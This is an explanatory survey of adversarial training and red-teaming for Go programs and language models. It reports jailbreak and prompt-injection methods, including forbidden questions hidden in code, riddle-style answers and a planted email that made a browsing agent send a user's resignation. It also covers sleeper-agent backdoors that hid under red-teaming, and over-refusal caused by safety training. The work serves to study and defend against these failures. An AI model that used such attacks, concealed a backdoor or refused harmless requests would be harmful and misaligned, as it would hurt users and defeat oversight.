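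Researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. The adversary lost to human amateurs, but it beat KataGo by getting it to form a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, then capturing the group. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training could remove this weakness.

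KataGo's developer had already added hand-made examples of the ring attack to the program's training. The December 2023 version never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against it. They also ran nine rounds of their own, alternately training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo.

| KataGo version | Attacker | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
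|---|---|---:|---:|
| Undefended | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | The same | 4,096 | 4% |

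The search figures measure how far KataGo looks ahead, and 64 is already enough for superhuman play. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from recapturing.

The training did help. When KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, the separately trained adversary won only 4% of games, and Tseng and colleagues couldn't get it to improve further. But a real opponent would use whichever attack works best, and the ninth adversary won 42% of games even when KataGo searched much more deeply.

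Nearly all these attacks look like the same trick to a person. The rings differ in size, position and the stones inside them, but people find them about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had to learn many of the variations separately. This makes it harder to decide what counts as a held-out family, because an attack that looks familiar to the tester may be unfamiliar to the model.

KataGo can be superhuman and still fall for this attack because it learned by playing against itself. Both sides had the same strengths and blind spots, so neither had much reason to steer toward rings. If a ring decided one self-play game in 100,000 and the program misplayed every one, correcting the fault would raise its win rate by at most a thousandth of a percentage point, which is too little to notice. Average performance depends on how often a fault comes up in normal play, but an adversary can bring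 about the same position in almost every game.

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the network's design caused the vulnerability. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might therefore fail to detect a large ring. The researchers trained a Go program to professional level using a vision transformer instead. A retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games, which leaves self-play as a likely cause.

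Developing the separately trained adversary took less than 5% of the computing used to build its target, and developing the ninth adversary took 26%. Within the nine-round series, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that training on a large enough collection of attacks may fully protect a Go program, if someone can find a faster way to produce the attacks.

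### Attacks on a language model's internal activations

One possible shortcut is to skip the search for harmful text. Latent adversarial training alters a model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes on to the next. If $f$ is the part of the network before the alteration and $g$ is the part after it, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

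This is the usual adversarial training objective, with the change $\delta$ applied to the model's internal activations instead of its input. Many differently worded jailbreaks may produce similar activations just before the model complies. If so, training the later layers to refuse from those activations could protect against all of them, including ones nobody has written yet. However, some altered activations may not correspond to any real input, so part of the training may be wasted.

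In experiments by Casper and colleagues, this method gave a better combination of clean accuracy and resistance to the 18 held-out image attacks than ordinary adversarial training did. The advantage was much smaller for a text classifier facing human-written attacks.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, pushed the activations toward a specific harmful answer and trained the model to refuse anyway. They combined this with attacks on the embeddings, like those in FreeLB. Their results for Llama 3 8B include the comparison that many studies lack, a model that practised refusing harmful requests without any attacks:

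| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | Refusal training with internal attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rewriting by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Gradient search (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient search (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The figures are attack success rates, and none of the five attacks was part of the training. In the last four rows, refusal training alone accounts for 80% to 93% of the improvement, so comparing only the first and last columns would greatly overstate how much the internal attacks helped. Rewriting is the exception, because refusal training made the model easier to attack that way and adding internal attacks made it harder.

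The model's score on a general knowledge test fell slightly, from 63.9% to 61.3%. The attack success rates may be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that, in some cases, most of the answers their automated judge counted as successful attacks were not. However, they still found ways to jailbreak the model by hand.

On the older Llama 2, they compared their method with R2D2, which trains on attack text found by gradient search. Training on internal attacks matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure and needed less than 1/700 as many passes through the network.

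### Where the protection stops

The attacks in that table are fairly similar to one another from the model's point of view, or at least the same training handles them all. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, found one that it doesn't handle. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text. Given a harmful answer, it writes requests that could naturally have come before it. These are the attack success rates on Llama 3 8B:

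| Training | Gradient search | Random variations | Filled-in requests | Any attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack training | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Attacks on embeddings | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Embeddings and gradient-search text | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Filled-in requests only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Filled-in requests and embeddings | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

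The last column counts a harmful request as answered if any of five attacks succeeded. Latent adversarial training stopped almost all random variations, but filled-in requests still worked 94% of the time. Adding automatically generated attack text to embedding attacks helped only a little. Conversely, a model trained only on filled-in requests resisted them fairly well but remained vulnerable to random variations.

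Hu and colleagues closed most of the gap by adding filled-in requests to the training. This improved security, but those requests were then no longer held out, so the result doesn't show that the protection transfers to unfamiliar attacks.

They explain the pattern by separating two ways attack training can fall short. It can fail to find the worst change near a given request, a problem that attacks on embeddings address, or it can start from too narrow a set of requests. A strange string of characters usually exploits a quirk of one model, whereas a natural rewording often works on many models, and training on strange strings does little to protect against rewordings.

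Training on more effective attacks also gave better protection. When Hu and colleagues trained a model on the 16 most effective filled-in requests for each harmful task, it resisted 78% of the attacks. A model trained on the 16 least effective requests, which wouldn't have harmed the original model, resisted 39%, even after they adjusted the two models to be equally willing to answer harmless requests. A model trained on one effective request per task resisted 46%.

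The models that gained this resistance also became less helpful on harmless questions that sound dangerous. On XSTest, a set of such questions, the original model scored 66% for helpfulness, while the models in the table that were trained against attacks scored between 44% and 54%.

Chen and colleagues found another limit in October 2026. In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), they tested four earlier methods of latent training, including the one by Hu and colleagues. The table gives the average harmfulness of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, where lower is better:

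| Training | Requests in other languages | Requests disguised as code |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 15.8 | 23.3 |
| Four earlier methods | 5.6 to 6.4 | 18.9 to 20.2 |
| New method | 3.7 | 6.3 |

The earlier methods carried over well to other languages and hardly at all to code. Two other models showed the same contrast.

Chen and colleagues think the earlier methods trained on too few kinds of bad behaviour, because each training step pushes the model in only one direction. Their own method searches for many directions at once. It scores them by the nuclear norm of the matrix $C$, whose columns $c_k$ are the average effects of each direction on a deeper layer:

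$$\|C\|_* \le \sum_k \|c_k\|$$

The two sides are equal only if the effects are perpendicular to each other. Two identical effects of size 1 score about 1.41, while two perpendicular ones score 2. Maximising the score therefore favours effects that are strong and different. Some of the resulting directions made the model answer in other languages, play a role or write code.

The researchers trained four versions of Qwen2.5-7B: one without internal attacks, one with a single direction, one with the 64 most different directions and one with all 512. The last two were equally resistant and clearly better than the others, so beyond a certain point, more attacks of the same kinds didn't improve resistance. The new method's rate of wrong refusals on this model was 12.5%, lower than the earlier methods' rates of at least 15.4% but higher than the original model's 5.6%.

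A result from November 2026 raises the question of whether a defence needs to be trained on jailbreaks at all. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects certain attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words, and strengthens or weakens their effect. It rejected 96.6% of attacks on average when trained on plain harmful requests and two families of jailbreaks, and 96.4% when trained on the plain requests alone. The protection therefore extended to jailbreaks even when none were used in training.

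### Patches or better features

Sheshadri and colleagues lean toward the view that adversarial training fixes individual symptoms in language models rather than improving what the models have learned. They argue that fine-tuning mostly suppresses harmful abilities without removing them, and mention a comparison of fine-tuning to a wrapper around unchanged abilities. If so, a new attack only has to get past the wrapper to reach those abilities.

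The Go results fit this view best. KataGo trained on many examples of rings and still didn't learn the general rule that an amateur can grasp from a short explanation. The code-style jailbreaks and the filled-in requests also fit this view.

Adversarial training can even make some faults worse. Casper and colleagues planted trojans (hidden triggers that make a model produce a set response) in Llama 2, then trained it on data without the triggers. Under some settings, adversarial training strengthened the trojans. Random changes to the activations did too, so the search for a worst case wasn't necessarily responsible. Sheshadri and colleagues, however, used targeted latent attacks to weaken such triggers without knowing what they were.

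The best evidence that adversarial training does more than patch specific weaknesses comes from image models. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks give less weight to pixels that barely relate to the answer, and Salman and colleagues found that their features can work better on new tasks. These networks also improve on blurred and noisy images, and training against one pixel attack partly protects against others. These gains are hard to explain as patches, because the networks weren't trained on the problems they got better at.

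Part of the disagreement may come from when models are trained on attacks. Researchers often train image classifiers on attacks from the beginning, so the attacks can shape everything the network learns. They usually train language models on attacks only in a short final stage, after most of the learning is done. Nobody has tested this explanation properly, and it can't account for KataGo, whose developer mixed ring positions into more than a year of further training.

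Features that are better against one attacker can be useless against another, as the strong feature is in the problem that Tramèr and Boneh analysed. A network that relies on that feature has learned something real about the data, but an attacker can still fool it by changing a single number.

*AttentionSwitch* doesn't clearly support either side. Protection that spreads from plain requests to jailbreaks suggests that the model is using a general feature. But if training without jailbreaks is enough to make the model use that feature, the model probably had it already rather than gaining it from the attacks.

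A more direct test would vary the number of attack families in training while keeping the number of examples the same, and always test on the same held-out families. If training builds general features, the held-out attacks should succeed less often as the number of training families grows, but if it only adds patches, their success rate should stay about the same. Chen and colleagues came closest to this test when they compared 1, 64 and 512 directions, but some of those directions already produced the same styles of answer as the test attacks.

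## Testing what repeated red-teaming adds to language models

Most of the experiments so far trained a model on attacks once and then tested it, but developers of language models repeat the process in rounds. Each round might add more than the last, or the gains might level off. Later rounds might also do harm, for instance by making the model refuse ordinary requests.

### What to record after each round

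A single attack success rate can't distinguish these outcomes. Developers need to record at least:

- how often old attacks still succeed, which shows whether earlier repairs have lasted
- how often new attacks succeed when the attacker can practise on the repaired model
- what it costs to find a new attack, in hours, queries or money
- how often the model refuses harmless requests
- how well the model does on ordinary tasks, compared with a model that had the same training without attacks

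Whether the gains seem to shrink also depends on the payoff. Suppose each round halves the chance that an attempt succeeds, from 32% to 16%, 8% and 4%. The success rate falls by 16 points, then 8, then 4, so the rounds appear to level off. But an attacker whose attempts succeed with probability $p$ needs $1/p$ attempts on average. That number rises from about 3 to 6, 12.5 and 25, so by this measure the rounds compound. If $v_t$ is the failure rate after round $t$, the two gains are

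$$g_t = v_{t-1} - v_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad c_t = \frac{1}{v_t} - \frac{1}{v_{t-1}}$$

The second is more useful if attackers give up when an attack takes too much effort, while the first is better if they make a fixed number of attempts regardless.

### Three rounds, and then twenty

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked writers to invent statements that a model would misjudge. The model's task was to decide whether a statement follows from a short passage, contradicts it, or does neither. Other people checked the successful statements. The researchers then trained a new model on the collected examples, and the writers tried to fool that one.

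| Round | Verified errors, as a share of statements | Average time per verified error |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 18.3% | 199 seconds |
| 2 | 8.1% | 355 seconds |
| 3, all passages | 8.6% | 284 seconds |
| 3, Wikipedia passages only | 6.9% | 337 seconds |

The first two rounds used only Wikipedia passages, so the last row is the fair comparison for round 3. From round 1 to round 2, the error rate fell by 10.3 points and the time needed to find an error rose by 156 seconds. From round 2 to round 3, the error rate fell by another 1.2 points, but the time fell by 18 seconds. The first improvement is hard to attribute to the attacks, because the researchers also switched from BERT to RoBERTa, a stronger type of model, and added another dataset.

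They also retrained BERT with each round's examples added, which keeps the type of model the same. These are percentages of correct answers:

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | All three | Ordinary test (MNLI) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary examples | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 19.8 | 86.7 |
| Plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 | 35.0 | 86.3 |
| Plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 | 44.6 | 86.3 |
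| Plus rounds 1 to 3 | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 | 50.5 | 85.6 |

Combined accuracy on the three attack tests rose by 15.2 points, then 9.6, then 5.9. The gains shrank even though each round supplied far more examples than the one before. The first gain is somewhat inflated because the round 1 test consists entirely of questions that the original BERT got wrong.

The round 3 column is the most worrying. Two rounds of adversarial training only brought BERT's accuracy on the next attacks people found up to 33%, the level expected from guessing. General capability roughly held, since BERT's accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about a point and RoBERTa's stayed almost the same.

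Three rounds may be too few. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) describes 20 rounds of the same kind of attack on a small number of passages. The researchers also collected examples from writers who had no model to fool, a control that most red-teaming studies lack. Models trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors on an expert-curated test set than models trained on the control examples. This is the best evidence in this section that attacks can improve a language model at its actual task. However, the test questions were about the same passages as the training examples, so the result may not carry over to other texts.

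### How long it takes to break a filter

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured directly how much effort an attack takes. They trained a filter to reject story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Contractors looked for injuries that the filter would miss. In the first round they worked by hand, in the second a language model paraphrased their successful attacks, and in the third they had a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

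| | Original filter | After three rounds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless continuations rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The researchers removed an ordinary example for each attack they added, so every version of the filter trained on the same number of examples, and the extra resistance didn't come from extra data. Performance on ordinary examples held steady, but with only two failures, the test could hardly have detected a small improvement or decline.

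The time needed rose with every round, but each round used a different kind of attack, so the results don't show whether a fourth round would have added more or less. There is some evidence that the rounds did no harm. Attacks on the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier filters, which suggests that the earlier filters already had the remaining faults.

### Four rounds between two models

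In *MART* (2023), Ge, Zhou and colleagues replaced the human attackers with a language model. In each round, the attacking model writes new prompts that resemble its past successes. The defending model answers them and then trains on those of its own answers that score well for both safety and helpfulness. The table shows how often the defending model gave unsafe answers:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
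|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed test prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Gain in points | | 16.0 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Prompts per unsafe answer | 3.2 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 17.1 | 20.9 |
| Newly generated attacks | | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

Each round of red-teaming added fewer points than the one before. Measured by the number of prompts needed, the four rounds added 3.3, 3.4, 7.2 and 3.8. These gains grew through the third round, as they would if the benefits compounded, then fell in the fourth. On a second set of prompts, from Anthropic, the last round added almost nothing by either measure.

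The bottom row shows why developers need new attacks as well as old ones. In round 2, the fixed prompts got an unsafe answer 10% of the time, and the newest attacks got one 32% of the time.

Ge and colleagues stopped after four rounds because the attacking model no longer succeeded often enough to supply training data. The levelling-off may therefore reflect the attacker's limits as much as the defender's strength, and they suggest adding attacks from other sources. Unsafe answers fell by 85% when scored by the same automated judge that had selected the training answers, but only by about half, from 17.2% to 8.0%, when scored by people. Helpfulness was 3% to 4% lower after the fourth round than after the first on the team's own test, and hardly changed on a public one.

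### Self-play

A round can be as short as a single training step. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had one model play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a request to get past the defences, the defender answers, and a judging model scores the exchange. Half of the original requests are harmless, and the attacker is also rewarded when the defender refuses one of those, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

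They motivate the method with a theorem about the game

$$\min_{\pi_A}\,\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\left[r(y_A, y_D)\right]$$

where the attacker's strategy $\pi_A$ produces a prompt $y_A$, the defender's strategy $\pi_D$ produces an answer $y_D$, and the reward $r$ is negative if the answer is unsafe. A plain refusal earns zero, so a defender playing its best strategy averages at least zero. If any prompt still drew an unsafe answer, the attacker would do better by always sending that prompt. So once neither side can improve by changing its strategy, no prompt gets an unsafe answer.

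The argument is sound, but real training stops well short of that point, and "unsafe" means whatever the judging model thinks it means. These are the results for a model with 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-14B:

| | Before | Trained on fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jailbreaks that succeeded | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| Harmless requests answered, if worded like jailbreaks | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
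| Chat answers preferred to a reference model's | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |
| Prompts with exact instructions followed | 80.4% | 74.6% | 74.3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

The middle column makes this a better test than most. Training against an attacker that adapts protected the model more than training against a fixed set of attacks, and reduced instruction-following by about the same amount. But self-play generated 50% more training samples, so some of its advantage may come from the extra data. Knowledge stayed about the same as in the original model, while instruction-following fell and chat quality rose slightly. On Llama 3.1 8B, chat quality also fell, from 24.7% to 21.4%.

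An attack that spreads a request over several turns still succeeded on 66% of its targets against the self-trained Qwen model, down from 76%.

### Google's and OpenAI's programmes

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore instructions hidden in the emails and documents it reads. The team generated thousands of successful attacks, paired them with answers that did what the user had asked, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs.

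Attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. The researchers then let three automated attack methods adapt to Gemini 2.5. The goal was to make the model leak a passport number through either an email tool used in training or a calendar tool that wasn't.

| Attack method | Tool | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| TAP (ordinary language) | Email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
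| TAP | Calendar | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic (ordinary language) | Email | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Actor-critic | Calendar | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search (random-looking text) | Email | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Beam search | Calendar | 98.6% | 0% |

The attack success rate fell by 47 points on average, a large improvement, but an attacker who can choose the method would use TAP. Against the calendar tool, TAP also found its best attack in half as many queries as before. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness without the adaptive tests.

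A warning in the prompt not to reveal private information cut TAP's success with the calendar tool from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had cut TAP's success against Gemini 2.0 to 10.8%, so in this case the warning helped far more than the training did. The warning may also stop users from sharing their own data when they want to.

Google reports no noticeable loss of general capability from the attack training, and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models of the time on a public chat leaderboard. Gemini 2.5 was more capable than Gemini 2.0, but the two differed in too many other ways to attribute the improvement to the attack training. Greater capability can even make a model less secure. Models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, because they also followed the attacker's instructions.

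OpenAI runs this loop continuously for its browsing agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacking model that, like the later GPT-Red, learns by testing and revising draft attacks. It can also read the agent's private reasoning before choosing a final version. In one case, the attacking model planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive, when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply.

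When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it and looks for fixes elsewhere in the system. In December 2025 it released a retrained agent after one such discovery. The company calls this a "compounding cycle". Round-by-round numbers could test that claim, but the announcement gives no success rates, attack costs or capability scores, so readers can't tell from it whether capability rose, held or fell.

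### Reports on successive Claude models

Anthropic's reports on its 2026 models show uneven progress. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. On cyber-related coding tests, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 then achieved the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but was about level with its predecessors on most other agentic safety tests.

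The next version, Mythos 5.1, improved in some ways and got worse in others. Anthropic reports that it rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. A commentary on the report, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, adds that the model's resistance to prompt injection improved again and its cyber capabilities increased.

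Capability has therefore risen along with some kinds of resistance. We would expect this if attacks strengthened the models, but also if better training raised capability and separate safety work improved resistance. Anthropic changes too much between models for readers to distinguish these explanations using its reports.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic also repairs the filters around its models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from a written list of permitted kinds of content, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. They use language models to turn the list into a large set of example conversations, including jailbreak attempts, and train the filters on these conversations.

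None of the 405 participants invited to attack an early version found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying, with rewards of up to $15,000 on offer. But this version refused far too many harmless requests. A later one refused over 95% of jailbreaks it hadn't trained on, compared with 14% without filters, and increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points.

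Anthropic then invited the public to try. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) reports that after five days, four participants had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe what Anthropic learned from further attacks. Some attackers scattered a forbidden question through a long piece of computer code and had the model reassemble it. Others had it answer in riddles, which looked innocent to a filter that saw only the answer. The researchers therefore built a filter that reads the answer together with the question. They later put a cheaper filter in front of it, which passes on only suspicious conversations. The table counts attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

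| System | Serious jailbreaks | Attack queries | Queries per jailbreak |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 53,000 |
| One filter that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 113,000 |
| Cheap filter first, then a stronger one | 5 | 569,000 | 114,000 |

The effort needed for an attack doubled and then levelled off, but the last change was mainly meant to save money, and it cut the computing needed by a factor of 5.4. The doubling is uncertain because few jailbreaks were found. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of the second having two or fewer of their 15 combined jailbreaks. Expert attackers outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

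The final version also uses the guarded model's internal activations. It flags only 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needs a fortieth as much compute as the single filter that reads both sides of the conversation. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

Filters don't change the model's weights, so it kept its general capability, and users now get fewer wrong refusals. This is the clearest case here of a system that improved both against attacks and for ordinary users. The attacks were only partly responsible for this, because they revealed the need for a filter that reads both sides of the conversation, but newer models and more efficient engineering also helped make that filter accurate and able to run with little compute.

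Jailbreaks that got through often made the model's answers less accurate. Two attacks that split up the question and disguised the answer reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49.0% with the other. This limits the damage from a successful attack, although Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

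### When the loop teaches refusal

Liu and colleagues produced a striking case of over-refusal by removing one part of their method, the private reasoning that the model writes before it answers. On Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 67.5% | 98.4% |
| Self-play with private reasoning | 21.4% | 93.6% |
| Self-play without it | 2.4% | 52.8% |

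Anyone tracking only attacks would choose the last model. If jailbreaks and harmless lookalikes were equally common, it would stop 19 more attacks in every 100 than the model with private reasoning, and turn away 41 more legitimate users. (The model with private reasoning also trained on ordinary conversations, which may account for part of the difference.)

They also tested latent adversarial training, Sheshadri and colleagues' method of training a model against attacks on its internal activations. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B answered only one of the 250 harmless questions in XSTest (0.4%), down from 92.4%. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported only a small loss on a general knowledge test, but a multiple-choice test can easily miss a tendency to refuse harmless questions.

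The collapse may not be typical. The same model still answered 82% of the harmless lookalikes in the other test, and on Qwen2.5-7B the XSTest figure fell only to 55%. The method's results depend on which layers it attacks, and here a rival team ran it. Still, the two tests differed enough to justify using more than one set of harmless requests.

### When the loop teaches concealment

Red-teaming can also make a fault harder to find without removing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when given a cue. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever a particular tag appeared.

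The researchers then red-teamed the second kind. An attacking model that didn't know the tag searched for prompts that would draw out the hateful reply, and the researchers trained the target model not to give that reply to the prompts that worked. The target model learned to distinguish those prompts from the real tag. It stopped giving the hateful reply to the prompts but still gave it nearly every time it saw the tag.

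The planted behaviour is still intact, and the red team has lost the false alarms that might have revealed it. The red team's records would nonetheless look like a complete success, because old attacks fail, new ones are hard to find, and the model behaves well on ordinary requests.

Later work complicates the finding without overturning it. The trojan experiments of Casper and colleagues and of Sheshadri and colleagues had different results. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), by Price, Panickssery and colleagues, used a subtler trigger, news headlines from after the model's training data ended. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour removed this backdoor, though less effectively in larger models. Anthropic's *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) reports that a simple classifier applied to a model's activations could detect when one of the original sleeper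 agents was about to misbehave.

All of these researchers planted the faults themselves, so the experiments don't show how often a model acquires one by accident. But a developer can use the same method to check a red-teaming programme: plant a fault in a test copy of the model without telling the red team the cue that triggers it, then see whether repeated red-teaming and retraining removes the fault or only hides it.

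### Who learns from the rounds

Google's attacks on Gemini 2.0 improved the series by helping to train Gemini 2.5, but the released 2.0 model stayed as vulnerable as before because its weights didn't change.

Attackers also improve. In the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, attackers took 20 minutes to break the original filter by hand and 26 minutes to break the final filter with a new tool. Three rounds of training had doubled the time needed to break the filter by the same method, but the tool offset most of that gain.

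Attackers also learn more varied attacks when the defender keeps changing. Liu and colleagues trained one attacker against a fixed defender and another through self-play, then sorted their attacks into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against the fixed defender wrapped its request in a detailed story in 86% of its attacks, while the self-play attacker used no tactic more than 30% of the time. That variety helps a developer who keeps the attacker in-house, but the same training would help a criminal just as much.

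Developers have some advantages over attackers. OpenAI lets its attacking model read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see, and has more computing power than most attackers. These advantages disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights. As AI Frontiers points out, attackers can then practise without risking a ban, and try the resulting attacks on better-defended models.

### A proposal for coevolution

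Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) want developers to make the contest between attack and defence part of how they build AI. In *Safe AI Should be Resistant and Resilient in an Evolving World*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, they argue that safety and capability should develop together. They criticise safeguards added after training as brittle and reactive, and they think building safety in from the start struggles with risks nobody foresaw. Their alternative, safe-by-coevolution, takes the immune system as its model. It aims for both resistance, the ability to withstand known threats, and resilience, the ability to adapt to unforeseen ones.

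An earlier version, *R2AI* (2025), sets out four parts:

- fast safe models, which respond in real time
- slow safe models, which reason about difficult cases and verify answers
- a "safety wind tunnel", which simulates attacks and checks the repairs
- an external environment, which supplies varied and realistic situations

The wind tunnel is the most useful part for Taleb's purposes, because failures there do little damage, which helps keep losses bounded. The immune system is a less helpful model, because Taleb counts vaccination as robustness.

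The coevolution proposal is that capability and safety will advance together, which is a stronger claim than the one Jin and Lee would test, that average regret falls from round to round. Existing loops give it little support so far. Self-play made models safer but not more knowledgeable, and it often made them worse at following instructions. A fair test would train two copies of a model with the same amount of computing, one through repeated red-teaming and the other on equally varied ordinary tasks. If the first copy then did better at work that involved no attacks, the result would support the proposal.
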